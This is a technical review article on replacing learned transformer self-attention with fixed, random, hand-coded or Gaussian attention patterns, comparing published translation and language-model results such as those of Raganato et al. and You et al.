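# Fixed, random and hard-coded attention as replacements for learned self-attention

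## What attention computes, and what changes when its weights are fixed

Self-attention moves information between the words of a text inside a transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. An ordinary transformer computes, for each text, how much every word should take from every other word. Since 2020, a number of researchers have replaced that computation with a fixed table of numbers. Some wrote the table by hand, while others drew it at random, trained it once for all texts, or averaged it from a trained model. If the model still works with the fixed table, at least part of what attention does never depended on the words.

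### The formula and its two jobs

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as a machine translation system. The model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the standard version. An attention head then multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. Stack the queries of all tokens as the rows of a matrix Q, do the same with the keys and values to get K and V, and the head's output is

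softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Each query and key has d entries, 64 in the standard model. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and very large scores leave the softmax with almost no gradient, so Vaswani and colleagues divide the scores by √d. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each row by its total. The results are the attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1 in each row. Multiplying them by V gives each token a weighted average of the values.

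Queries and keys determine where a token's information comes from, while values and the output projection determine what that information is. The output projection is a learned matrix that combines the results of all the heads in a layer. The standard model runs eight heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own query, key and value matrices and therefore its own table of weights.

Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, a small two-step network that transforms each token's vector separately and in the same way. In a transformer, only attention carries information from one position to another.

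The 2017 model has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the source sentence, and every token in it can attend to every other. The decoder generates the translation one token at a time. Its self-attention has a causal mask, which sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes their weights zero, so no token can draw on words the model has not yet generated. The decoder also has cross-attention, in which the queries come from the translation so far and the keys and values come from the encoder. Most current language models have only a decoder, with a causal mask and no cross-attention.

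Two scores recur in this literature, BLEU and perplexity. BLEU rates a machine translation from 0 to 100 by how much its word sequences overlap with those of a reference translation. The best English-to-German model of Vaswani and colleagues scored 28.4, more than 2 points above all earlier systems, so a one-point difference is not trivial. Perplexity, which is used for language models, is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to about the same uncertainty as a choice among five equally likely tokens.

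### Four tokens, worked by hand

In a four-token example, the values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, single numbers instead of vectors to keep the arithmetic short. The queries and keys give the last token the weights [0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1], so its output is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.4. If these weights are replaced with a fixed row that always copies the previous token, [0, 0, 1, 0], the queries and keys are no longer needed and the output becomes 6. A uniform row, [0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25], gives 5.

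For a different text with the values 8, 2, 1 and 5, the previous-token row gives 1 and the uniform row gives 4. The attention weights are the same as before, but both outputs have changed because the values come from the new text. A layer with fixed attention therefore still responds to its input. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their own fixed heads in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, noting that the value and output projections are still trained and that the head's output still depends on the input through the values.

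A fixed row also can't adapt when the relevant token changes position. Suppose the token that the last position needs is third in the first text but first in the second. Ordinary attention can compute a new row for the second text, such as [0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1], which gives an output of 6.4. A model that keeps the old row, [0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1], outputs 2.3, most of which comes from tokens that no longer matter.

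Let X be the matrix of token vectors that enters the head. Ordinary attention computes Q, K and V from X, and Q and K appear inside an exponential. With a fixed table P, the head computes P X W, where W is the value matrix. This is a linear function of X, so doubling the input doubles the output, and the feed-forward networks have to supply nearly all of the layer's non-linear computation. Fixing the table also removes the query and key matrices, which in the standard model contain 2 × 512 × 512 = 524,288 parameters per layer, half of those in the attention layer's projections.

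### How far the weights may depend on the input

The replacements differ in how much of the input they still use to set the weights. From most to least, the options are these.

1. Weights from token pairs. This is ordinary attention, where each score needs one token's query and another's key. A model known as Frozen-QK belongs here too. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) compares it with a fully trained transformer: its query and key matrices keep their random starting values for good, but the weights still change with every input.
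2. Weights from the single token. In the "Dense" variant of *Synthesizer* (2020), a small network turns each token into its own row of weights without reference to any other token.
3. Weights learned once for all inputs. The same paper's "Random" variant has a single table with a row and a column for every position. The table starts random and training then adjusts it like any other parameter, so "trained random attention" is a less misleading name.
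4. Weights written by hand, or averaged. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, wrote rows such as the previous-token row above, and You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, used a bell curve centred on a nearby token. The method in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) instead takes a trained model, runs unlabelled text through it and averages each head's weights.
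5. Frozen random weights. MixiT, another model in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, has random tables that never receive any training.
6. No mixing at all. Self-attention disappears, and each token keeps to itself.

Input-independent attention here means any table that depends on positions alone, whether it is learned once, hand-written, averaged or frozen at random. (*Efficient Transformers* (2020), a survey, uses the term "unconditional token-mixing".) The order of this list does not indicate quality. Neither a hand-written table nor a frozen random one contains trained numbers, but someone chose the hand-written one after looking at real attention heads.

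To interpret the loss from any replacement for self-attention, we need to know how much a model loses with no self-attention at all. You et al. measured this for English-to-Romanian translation. Their full model scored 33.0 BLEU, and a model with no self-attention in the encoder or decoder scored 27.0. The second model kept cross-attention, so its decoder could still use information from individual source words. A fixed pattern that also lost 6 points on this task would have contributed nothing.

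A layer with fixed attention heads can still adapt a little how it combines tokens to suit the input. MixiT became notably more accurate with more heads on decimal addition and on balancing parentheses. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* offers an intuitive explanation. Each extra head adds another random mixture of the tokens, and the feed-forward network can give more weight to one mixture or another depending on the input, so it does some of the selection that attention would otherwise do.

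Fixed weights are easy to confuse with fixed sparsity masks, which are far more common in practice. A mask only says which positions a token may attend to. *AdaSplash* (2025) gives windowed and block-sparse attention as examples of such fixed patterns, whose purpose is to save computation on long texts. Inside the window the model still computes queries, keys and scores as usual. If a mask lets the last of our four tokens see only the third and the fourth, the row might be [0, 0, 0.9, 0.1] for one text and [0, 0, 0.2, 0.8] for the next. The two ideas meet only when the mask leaves a single position open: the weights have to sum to 1, so that position gets all of it and there is nothing left to learn. (This happens to the first token of every causal language model, which can attend only to itself.)

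Sparsity can also depend on the input. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (Correia, Niculae and Martins, 2019) replaced softmax, which never gives a weight of exactly zero, with α-entmax, which can. At α = 1 it is the same as softmax, and as α grows it gives zero weight to more of the low-scoring positions. Each head learned its own α. The positions with zero weight vary from sentence to sentence, so the pattern is not fixed, though the attention weights can be just as sparse as in a fixed pattern.

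### Why anyone tried it

The idea came from a couple of years of research into the internals of translation models. In *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) trained transformers to translate from English into seven languages, with training sets of about 200,000 to 51 million sentence pairs, and plotted the encoders' attention weights. Four patterns appeared across the models: attention to the word itself, to the previous word, to the next word, and to the end of the sentence. They selected heads with readable plots by eye, so the plots don't show how common the patterns are.

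In a second experiment in the same paper, Raganato and Tiedemann used each head's weights to build a grammatical tree for each sentence, then compared it with a reference tree. The best head scored 38.9 out of 100, while a trivial tree that chains each word to its neighbour scored 35.1. The higher-scoring heads also linked each word to the next one, so a good deal of what could have passed for syntax was adjacency.

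In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) identified positional heads with a rule rather than by visual inspection. They call a head positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice that position was always the token just before or just after. These heads were sharp, with their largest weight averaging more than 0.8, and they were mostly the same heads that ranked as most important to the translation in a separate analysis.

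Voita and colleagues found other heads that a fixed table of positions could not reproduce. In their English-to-Russian model, one head pointed from a verb to its direct object 78% of the time, while always guessing the most common distance was right 41% of the time. For some relations, though, guessing from position was almost as accurate as the best head. From a noun to its adjective, the head was right 74% of the time and the positional guess 72%. Another head, in the first layer, pointed to the rarest words in the sentence regardless of their position.

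They then pruned heads by giving each one a gate, a number that multiplies its output, and adding a training penalty that pushed as many gates as possible to zero. Pruning 38 of the English-to-Russian model's 48 encoder heads lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15. The positional and syntactic heads were the last to be pruned. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, reached a similar conclusion by switching off the 96 encoder heads of a larger English-to-French model one at a time. Only 8 of those removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of the 8 improved it.

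The two studies differ on how many heads can be removed. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of all heads from the translation model, and 40% from BERT (a pretrained encoder for classification and similar tasks), before performance fell sharply. The difference probably comes mostly from the procedure. Michel and colleagues removed heads from a finished model without further training, while Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder as heads were removed. This let the remaining heads take on some of the lost functions, and positional heads began to track syntax as well. Removing heads one by one shows only that each head is dispensable while all the others remain.

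The extra heads may still have helped during training. Voita and colleagues also trained small models from scratch with only the heads that had survived pruning, and these did worse than the pruned models. With 26 of the model's 144 heads remaining, the pruned version scored 28.90 and the one trained from scratch 28.41, against 29.6 for the full model. Michel and colleagues found a compatible pattern when they repeated their pruning at every stage of training. All heads mattered about equally in the first epochs, and some became expendable only later. More recent theory gives a reason to expect expendable heads. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), about one head per hidden feature of the data has to stay and the rest can be removed. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) also treats redundancy among trained heads as something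 a theory should explain.

The two findings support fixed patterns for different reasons. Almost anything can replace an expendable head, while a head that matters but always points to the previous token can be written as a line of code. Raganato et al. relied on the second argument, questioning why a model should need millions of sentence pairs to learn something so trivial. You et al. first checked a small English-to-German model of their own and found that, on average, most heads put their largest weight close to the current position. That average can hide a lot of variation between sentences, so the real test was to replace the learned attention and measure how much translation quality fell.

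### How a trained head becomes a template

An attention head can learn to disregard the tokens, even though its scores come from token vectors, because positional encodings add information about position to those vectors. Designers add them because the attention formula doesn't account for token order. Vaswani and colleagues chose sine and cosine waves of different lengths because they guessed that these would let the model easily learn to attend by relative position.

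Many current language models use rotary positional encodings (RoPE) instead. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. The fastest pair rotates by one radian per token, and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of that. When the model computes the score between a query and a key, the two rotations partly cancel, so the tokens' positions affect the score only through the distance between them.

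*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build a previous-token head from these rotations. Every token has the same key, so content has no effect, and the query is that key rotated back by one step. For the fastest-rotating pair, the score is proportional to the cosine of (distance − 1), which is 1 for the previous token and 0.54 for both the current token and the one two places back. The cosine rises to 0.96 at a distance of seven, because six radians is nearly a full turn, but the slower pairs have not completed a turn by then, so the previous token still scores highest. Longer query and key vectors make the pattern arbitrarily sharp.

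Barbero and colleagues prove that, without positional encodings, a single head cannot give more weight to the nearer of two copies of a token. Both copies have the same key, so they receive the same score and therefore the same weight.

They also found such heads in trained models. In the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, one of the 16 heads attends to the current token and another to the previous one, and both depend mainly on the fastest rotations. Most of the model's attention uses mainly the slow rotations, which barely change with distance and so suit the matching of content. Fast rotations are used mainly in the first and last layers. This evidence comes from one model examined in detail, with consistent results from Llama 3.1 8B, and does not establish what fraction of heads are positional. The same researchers also trained 2-billion-parameter models from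 scratch on Wikipedia text. Perplexity was 4.46 with RoPE and 4.86 with no positional encoding, which gives a rough idea of the value of positional information as a whole.

The previous-token head in Gemma does template routing, which means it moves information between positions by a pattern that does not change with the content of the tokens. The term applies however the model produces the pattern. Gemma computes queries, keys and a softmax for every text and gets nearly the same table of attention weights each time. Hard-coding the rows of that table produces the pattern without computing queries, keys or a softmax.

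A head can look positional and still depend on which tokens are in the text. Barbero and colleagues describe another Gemma head that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. It uses fast rotations to find the previous position and, they believe, slow ones to fall back on the start marker. Averaged over many texts, its attention table would put most of the weight on the start marker and a little on the previous token. Replacing the head's attention with this average would preserve those positions but remove its response to apostrophes.

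## Hand-written position patterns in translation encoders

Raganato and colleagues took attention patterns that recurred in trained encoders and built them into the model before training. In each encoder layer, seven of the eight heads use fixed attention weights, and the eighth learns its queries and keys. A six-layer encoder therefore has 42 fixed heads out of 48. The decoder keeps its learned self-attention and cross-attention.

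### The seven patterns

For the token at position i, the seven fixed heads attend to:

1. the current token
2. the previous token
3. the next token
4. the wider context to the left
5. the wider context to the right
6. the end of the sentence
7. the start of the sentence

The first three put a weight of 1 on a single position. The fourth covers positions 0 to i − 2. It skips the current and previous tokens, which already have heads of their own, and it favours nearby tokens through a cubic function. Counting positions from 0, the weight on position j is

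(j + 1)³ / (1³ + 2³ + … + (i − 1)³)

Raganato and colleagues use the example sentence "a master of science fic## tion .", in which the tokenizer has split "fiction" into two pieces. The second piece, "tion", is at position 5, so its left-context head covers positions 0 to 3. The weights are proportional to the cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64, which add up to 100, so the head gives 1% of its weight to "a", 8% to "master", 27% to "of" and 64% to "science". The right-hand pattern is the mirror image.

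The weight spreads over more tokens as the sentence goes on. At position 21, the left-context head covers 20 tokens, and the nearest gets only 18% of the weight, though the nearer half still gets 93%. The head therefore favours recent tokens without singling one out, and late in a long sentence it comes closer to a weighted average of the last several words.

These patterns have a small problem when the tokenizer splits a word. If "fiction" becomes "fic##" and "tion", the token before "tion" is only the other half of the same word. Raganato and colleagues therefore also tried a word-based variant, in which the patterns count whole words. In "science fiction", the previous word is then "science" for both pieces of "fiction". Neither variant needs a parser or any other outside knowledge about the language. The patterns require only each token's position and, in the word-based variant, which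 tokens belong to the same word.

The hand-written patterns remove only about 2.75 million query and key parameters over six layers, out of about 60 million in the whole network. This saving is too small to justify using them unless they also improve the translations.

### German and English, with a one-head control

The main experiment used 2.9 million German–English sentence pairs and tested translation in both directions. Raganato and colleagues varied the encoder from one layer to six and gave the decoder either one layer or six. At each size, they compared a fully learned model with the two fixed variants and a control that has only one head, which is learned, in each encoder layer.

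The control is needed because Voita and colleagues had shown through pruning that most encoder heads are expendable. A model with seven fixed heads might therefore do well simply because it hardly needs those heads. If one learned head alone translated just as well, the fixed patterns would not be improving translation.

Raganato and colleagues compared English-to-German models with six encoder and six decoder layers. The fully learned model scored 25.02 BLEU. Replacing seven learned heads in each encoder layer with hand-written patterns lowered the score to 24.63, while removing those heads altogether lowered it to 23.87. The patterns therefore recovered 0.76 of the 1.15 points lost, or about two-thirds. However, the seven learned heads added little to begin with, since the model with one learned head per encoder layer and an unchanged decoder already reached 95% of the full model's BLEU.

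In Raganato and colleagues' German-to-English model with six encoder layers and one decoder layer, fixed heads lowered the translation score from 29.31 to 28.61, a statistically significant drop. Their conclusion that the encoder can be simplified drastically without any degradation in translation quality is therefore slightly too strong. Li and colleagues' 2026 description of the result as replacement "with little loss" is more accurate.

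The shallow decoder probably contributed to the 0.7-point loss. Each decoder layer has its own cross-attention, which remained fully learned in all these models. A six-layer decoder can therefore select source tokens by content six times, while a one-layer decoder can do so only once and has to rely on what the encoder has already computed. If this explanation is right, models with fixed encoder heads still need content-based selection, but some of it moves to the decoder's cross-attention.

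The paper's most extreme model fits this account. Raganato and colleagues also fixed the eighth head, giving it a weight of 1 on the last token of the sentence, so no encoder head compared tokens with each other. They conclude that the encoder can do without its learned head if the decoder has enough layers.

They also trained on 11.5 million sentence pairs, four times as many as in the main experiment, and claim no degradation there either. This is the harder test for a template, since more data gives learned heads more opportunity to improve on it. Still, all of these training sets were of a usual size for translation research in 2020, and the models are small by the standards of today's language models.

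### Which patterns the model uses

Raganato and colleagues tested the importance of each head in their trained models by masking one head at a time, across all encoder layers, when translating the test set. Masking the previous-token head lowered BLEU by up to 5.7 points, while masking the current-token head barely lowered it. They conclude that only the patterns for adjacent and previous tokens contribute significantly to translation quality.

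The current-token head was likely to be redundant. A transformer adds each attention layer's output to the layer's input (a residual connection), so every token's own vector is carried forward whether or not a head copies it. Raganato and Tiedemann had seen this pattern in trained encoders, so ordinary training can also produce a head that duplicates what the residual connection already does.

The 5.7-point drop measures how much a finished model depends on its previous-token head when the rest of the network has no chance to adjust to the masking. The one-head control was trained without the previous-token pattern or any of the other six, and in the 6+6 English-to-German setting it scored only 1.15 points below the full model. A network trained without the pattern evidently gets most of the same information some other way. The masking test shows which fixed heads a trained model relies on,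 but not how much translation quality would fall if the model had been trained without them.

### Long sentences, agreement and ambiguous words

A model can mistranslate a rare but important kind of word without its BLEU score dropping much. Raganato and colleagues therefore ran three narrower tests, each on an aspect of translation that position patterns might be expected to harm.

They computed BLEU separately for sentences of different lengths because neighbour patterns might move information slowly. The previous-token heads can carry information about a word only one position per layer, or six positions in a six-layer encoder. Information from farther away has to come through the blurred context heads or the learned head.

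The second test measured subject-verb agreement using LingEval97, a set of contrastive translation pairs. The model scores two given translations of a source sentence, one correct and one with a single deliberate error, such as a plural verb after a singular subject. It passes if it assigns the correct translation the higher probability. Raganato and colleagues broke the accuracy down by the distance between subject and verb, since fixed attention to neighbouring words should fail first when the two are far apart.

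The third test used two contrastive suites for ambiguous words, ContraWSD and MuCoW. The German word *Schlange*, for instance, can mean a snake or a queue of people, and the wrong candidate translation uses the wrong meaning. Raganato and colleagues found that switching off the learned head hurt accuracy on this test. In their conclusions, they single out lexical ambiguity from the three phenomena and warn that heads based on locality may impair the extraction of the semantic features needed to resolve it.

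That makes sense given how the patterns work. *Schlange* can mean "snake" or "queue", and the word that settles which, such as "zoo" or "checkout", might be two positions away or fifteen. Unless that word is close, the fixed context heads give it very little weight.

The BLEU results and the ambiguity results don't really conflict. Most words in a news text don't need a distant clue to resolve their meaning, so an average over all words mostly reflects the easy ones. I would not call a 0.39 BLEU difference harmless, because it may come disproportionately from the sentences where understanding the context matters most.

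### Why the patterns helped on small data

With small training sets, the fixed heads did better than the learned ones. On Vietnamese-to-English, with 133,000 sentence pairs, Raganato and colleagues raised the score from 26.15 to 29.16 by fixing seven heads per layer. Their other small sets were English-to-Vietnamese, German-to-English (159,000 pairs) and Korean-to-English (90,000). They conclude that locality patterns help when data is scarce.

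A gain of 3 points could mean that templates are enough for a small translation model, and that writing them in removes the need to learn them. It could also mean that the learned heads in the comparison were undertrained, so that almost any sensible replacement would have looked good. In that case, better training of the ordinary model should produce a similar gain without fixed heads.

*Optimizing Transformer for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (Araabi and Monz, 2020) tuned an ordinary transformer on German-to-English talks from IWSLT 2014. With 165,000 sentence pairs, tuning raised the score from 32.1 under the default settings to 35.2, with every head still learned. Tuning helped more on smaller samples of the same data, raising the score from 28.0 to 31.9 with 80,000 pairs and from 16.8 to 24.1 with 20,000.

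Some of that improvement came from having fewer heads. When Araabi and Monz went from eight heads to two on the 20,000-pair sample, BLEU rose from 16.7 to 19.0. Raising dropout, which randomly zeroes part of the network's activity during training to prevent memorisation, added another 2.9 points. On the full set, the same two steps added 0.6 and 1.1. A small data set is apparently not enough to train eight heads properly, and fixing seven of them is one way to avoid having to. The best number of heads varies between corpora, though. In English–Irish experiments, *Enhancing Neural Machine Translation of Low-Resource Languages* (2024) reports that the best model used two heads on a corpus of about 55,000 lines and eight on another of 88,000.

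Nguyen and Salazar (2019), in *Transformers without Tears*, trained on the same number of English–Vietnamese pairs and found that the original transformer layout often failed to train at all with a standard choice of random starting values. Its best attempt reached 5.76 BLEU on the development set. Multiplying the spread of the attention layers' starting values by about 0.63 raised the score above 28. They point out that the products between queries and keys can compound differences in scale. A fixed head has no queries or keys, so it can't fail in this way.

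With that repaired, the learned model of Nguyen and Salazar scored 31.94 on the English-to-Vietnamese test set, and further changes to normalisation raised this to 32.79. The best published result they compared against was 29.09. In *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020) rescaled every query and key to length 1 before taking their product, and multiplied the result by a learned number. Their rerun of the earlier model scored 32.41, and the rescaling raised this to 33.18. Both scores are above those of the fixed-head models on this language pair. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable, but Raganato and colleagues computed theirs on lower-cased text, which usually raises BLEU.

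Henry and colleagues conjecture that ordinary dot products can grow so large that one token gets nearly all the weight, which makes it hard for a head to learn a more diffuse pattern. *Attention Link* (Min, 2023) similarly argues that attention learned from little data is too sparse, but shows this for only one sentence pair. Sparseness can't be the whole problem, because the most useful pattern in the masking test was the previous-token pattern, which puts all its weight on one position. The head has to attend to a useful token, and a head trained on little data may well have learned to attend to a poor one.

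So the 3-point gain is good evidence that a hand-written template beats a badly trained head, but much weaker evidence that templates are all a small model needs. Separating the two claims would require adding the seven patterns to a tuned model and checking whether any of the gain remained, which none of these papers did.

### A later test with neighbouring tokens

Loem, Takase and colleagues (2022) came closest to such a test two years later in *Are Neighbors Enough?*, but with a different replacement. They removed self-attention from both the encoder and the decoder and combined each token directly with its neighbours. Each encoder layer joins a token's vector and those of the four tokens on either side into one long vector, then passes it through several learned matrices in parallel. The decoder layers use only the token and the four before it.

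This is still template routing, but a hand-written head assigns each neighbour a single number, while this layer gives each neighbour its own block of a learned matrix. The layer can therefore take one kind of information from the previous token and another from the next. The encoder also received non-local information through a summary of the entire sentence, made by taking the largest value in each dimension across all tokens.

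On German-to-English with 160,000 pairs, the neighbour model of Loem and colleagues scored 35.49 and the ordinary transformer 35.34. On English-to-German with 4.5 million pairs, the scores were 27.15 and 27.20. All four are averages over three training runs. In the German-to-English comparison, the learned baseline was about as strong as the tuned one of Araabi and Monz, and the advantage of a local template on small data fell to 0.15 points. The two templates are different, so this doesn't show how the seven patterns would have scored against such a baseline, but it suggests that the earlier gain came mainly from undertrained heads.

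The neighbour model needed more layers to roughly match the transformer. On the English-to-German validation set, it scored 25.69 with six layers and 26.00 with eight, while the six-layer transformer scored 26.02. The eight-layer model was still similar in size, with 62 million parameters against the transformer's 61 million. Extra layers help because each one extends a token's reach by a few positions. The sentence summary was unnecessary, since the score was 26.11 when Loem and colleagues removed it and gradually widened the window from the lower layers to the upper ones.

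They also replaced self-attention in one half of the model at a time, again measuring BLEU on the validation set:

| Encoder | Decoder | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | Self-attention | 26.02 |
| Neighbours | Self-attention | 25.95 |
| Neighbours | Neighbours | 26.00 |
| Self-attention | Neighbours | 26.46 |

Only the last row differs significantly from the ordinary transformer, and it is an improvement. This counts slightly against the idea that the encoder is best suited to templates. Raganato and colleagues did not change the decoder, but in this later experiment the decoder's self-attention was the most dispensable part of the model. Cross-attention again stayed in place throughout.

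Translation has meanwhile moved to large language models, which usually have no separate encoder to simplify. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the attention heads that matter most when such a model translates between Chinese and English. Some were positional heads, which spread their attention evenly over the input instead of focusing on a neighbouring token. Others attended mainly to the source words, and a third kind responded to cues such as the name of the target language. The study did not replace any heads with fixed patterns, and the last two kinds would be poor candidates because the tokens they attend to can appear anywhere in the prompt.

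## Gaussian heads centred on neighbouring tokens

Raganato and colleagues changed only the encoder, and most of their models kept one learned head in each layer. In the same year, You and colleagues hard-coded every self-attention head in both the encoder and the decoder. They also used a narrower set of patterns, in which each head is a bell curve over a few neighbouring tokens and none covers the wider context or the ends of the sentence. Cross-attention stayed learned in their main model, because hard-coding it as well lowered BLEU much further.

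### The curve and its edges

The curve is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If a head has its centre at position c, the token at position i gives position j the weight

exp(−(j − c)² / 2) / √(2π)

where c is i − 1, i or i + 1, depending on the head. The formula contains no query, no key and no learned number.

The centre gets a weight of 1/√(2π), or 0.399. The weight falls to e^(−1/2) of this, or 0.242, one step away, and to e^(−2) of this, or 0.054, two steps away. In a head centred on the current token, the weights of that token and the two on each side add up to 0.991, and the tokens three steps away get only 0.004 each. In preliminary runs, other standard deviations made no significant difference.

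Each layer has only two different curves, so several of its four or eight heads share a curve. Each head still has its own value matrix, so heads that share a curve can take different information from the same tokens.

Near the start or end of a sentence, part of the curve falls outside the text. "Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation" cuts that part off and does not rescale the rest to sum to 1. For the first token, a head centred on the previous token peaks before the sentence begins. The remaining weights are 0.242 on the first token, 0.054 on the second and 0.004 on the third, about 0.30 in total. With the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 from the earlier four-token example, this head outputs 0.73 for the first token, while rescaled weights would give 2.42. Ordinary attention could not output 0.73 here, because its weights sum to 1 and an average can't be lower than the smallest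 value, 2.

The decoder has another edge at the current token, since the later words don't exist yet. If the weights stay unscaled there too, a decoder head centred on the current token has a total weight of about 0.70 at nearly every position. This is probably harmless, because the value matrix can grow to compensate. It can't compensate separately at the first token, because every position shares the matrix.

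*Modeling Localness for Self-Attention Networks* (2018) had already used a bell curve to adjust learned attention. It adds −(j − P)² / 2σ² to each score before the softmax, and the model predicts the centre P and width σ for each token. After the softmax, this roughly multiplies the learned weights by a bell curve, so distant tokens lose weight, but a strong match between a query and a key still counts. If the query-key scores were all zero and P and σ were fixed, the result would be the 2020 version's curve, apart from the scaling at the edges.

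### Choosing the centres

To justify using local curves, You and colleagues checked where learned heads put their largest weight. In a small English-to-German model with five layers of two heads each, both heads in the first encoder layer put that weight within one or two tokens of the current position. The decoder's heads varied more, but most were still local on average.

This measurement captures only the peak. A head could put 10% of its weight on a neighbour, spread the other 90% thinly over the sentence and still count as local. Language models do contain stable heads this diffuse, which a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 could not reproduce. Li and colleagues found that the heads whose weights varied least between texts put 19.0% of their weight on the latest 64 tokens, against 40.7% for other heads in the same layers. Fixing a quarter of all heads in this way raised perplexity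 by 0.77%.

You and colleagues then searched for the best centres on the small English–German dataset. They varied the curves in the lowest and highest layers and kept those in the middle layers the same:

| Encoder centres | Decoder centres | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Previous, previous | Previous, previous | 27.4 |
| Previous, previous | Current, current | 27.8 |
| Previous, previous | Previous, current | 28.1 |
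| Previous, next | Previous, current | 30.3 |

The largest gain, 2.2 points, came from letting the lowest and highest encoder layers use the next token as well as the previous one. The encoder has access to the whole source sentence, so a pattern that covers only one side ignores half of the nearby context. You et al. conclude that, in general, the heads in a layer should focus on different tokens. A poor choice of pattern in just two layers lowers the score by nearly 3 points, so the success of the best configuration doesn't mean that any local pattern would work.

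### Scores on small and large datasets

The models for all the other translation tasks then used the best centres unchanged. The datasets come from two annual translation workshops, IWSLT and WMT.

| Task | Training pairs | Learned self-attention | Gaussian self-attention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT16 English–German | 197,000 | 30.0 | 30.3 | +0.3 |
| IWSLT16 German–English | 197,000 | 34.4 | 34.8 | +0.4 |
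| IWSLT17 English–Japanese | 223,000 | 20.9 | 20.7 | −0.2 |
| IWSLT17 Japanese–English | 223,000 | 11.6 | 10.9 | −0.7 |
| WMT16 English–Romanian | 612,000 | 33.0 | 32.9 | −0.1 |
| WMT16 Romanian–English | 612,000 | 33.1 | 32.8 | −0.3 |
| WMT14 English–German | 4.5 million | 26.8 | 26.3 | −0.5 |
| WMT14 English–French | 10.5 million | 40.3 | 39.1 | −1.2 |

You et al. describe the two models' scores as almost identical on all of these datasets. That is fair for most of them, but on English–French, the largest, the drop is 1.2 points. The 0.3-point gain on English–German is probably slightly inflated, because they measured it on the same development set they used to choose the centres.

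Dataset size isn't the only factor, since Japanese–English lost 0.7 points with only 223,000 pairs. The pattern is clearer in a larger replication by Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2021). In *Recurrent Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, they trained the same Gaussian model on ten tasks and found an average loss of 0.67 BLEU. The two Turkish tasks, with 210,000 pairs, changed little (one lost 0.10 points and the other gained 0.24), while all eight larger tasks lost between 0.33 and 1.15 points.

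Among those eight, the loss did not grow with the amount of data. Chinese–English lost 1.15 points with 1.9 million sentence pairs, and English–French lost 1.14 with 36 million. In the original experiment, English–French had lost about as much with less than a third of the data. Learned self-attention therefore seems to need a certain amount of data to outperform the Gaussian heads, after which its advantage levels off at about a point or less. This fits the low-resource results for hand-written patterns, where the learned heads had too little data to train well.

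Some of the loss comes from the bell curve rather than from using the same weights for every sentence. Zeng and colleagues also tested a replacement of their own, whose tables are identical for every sentence but learned during training. On English–French, it lost 0.35 points where the Gaussian heads lost 1.14. (On the other tasks, they gave their own method extra dropout in its attention layers, which makes those comparisons less even.)

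### From a curve to a single neighbour

A bell curve gives some weight to every token in the sentence. To find out whether the distant ones matter, You and colleagues cut the curve down to three tokens with the weights 0.242, 0.399 and 0.242. This turns the head into a convolution, which slides the same weights along the sentence. They then dropped the weights altogether, so that each head copies the value vector of one neighbouring token. They call this indexing. A program can do it by looking up the right row in a table, without any multiplication.

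| Task | Full curve | Three tokens | One neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German (IWSLT16) | 30.3 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
| English–Romanian (WMT16) | 32.4 | 32.3 | 31.4 |

Cutting the curve to three tokens lowered BLEU by at most 0.2 points. Indexing lowered it by 0.5 points for German and 1.0 for Romanian, so spreading some weight around the centre helps. One likely reason is that two indexing heads with different centres cover only two tokens, while two bell curves cover five or six with usable weights. In preliminary experiments, uniform weights in the encoder also lowered BLEU.

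The German result is still surprising. With indexing, each word in a five-layer encoder can draw on only five tokens on each side, yet the model scored within 0.2 points of the ordinary transformer. The decoder has to use cross-attention to combine information from source words that are farther apart.

More recent theory helps explain why copying a neighbour works well alongside attention over the whole text. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) studies a simplified transformer with limited numerical precision and no positional encodings. If its heads can attend to any earlier token, it can recognise whether a text begins with a given token but not whether it ends with one. If its heads can attend only to the last few tokens, the reverse is true. A transformer with both kinds of head can do both.

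In Li and Cotterell's proofs, the most useful local window contains only one token, so the head copies the previous token. A wider window can show that a word occurred in the last few positions, but not at which position. In their experiments on WikiText-2, a small corpus of Wikipedia articles, they also got the lowest perplexity by mixing one-token heads with unrestricted ones.

Two differences may explain why the blurred heads beat indexing in translation despite this result. A bell curve gives different weights to different distances, so it preserves some information about order that an evenly weighted window loses, and the translation models also have positional encodings. Both studies combine local heads with something that can reach the whole text, which in the translation models is cross-attention.

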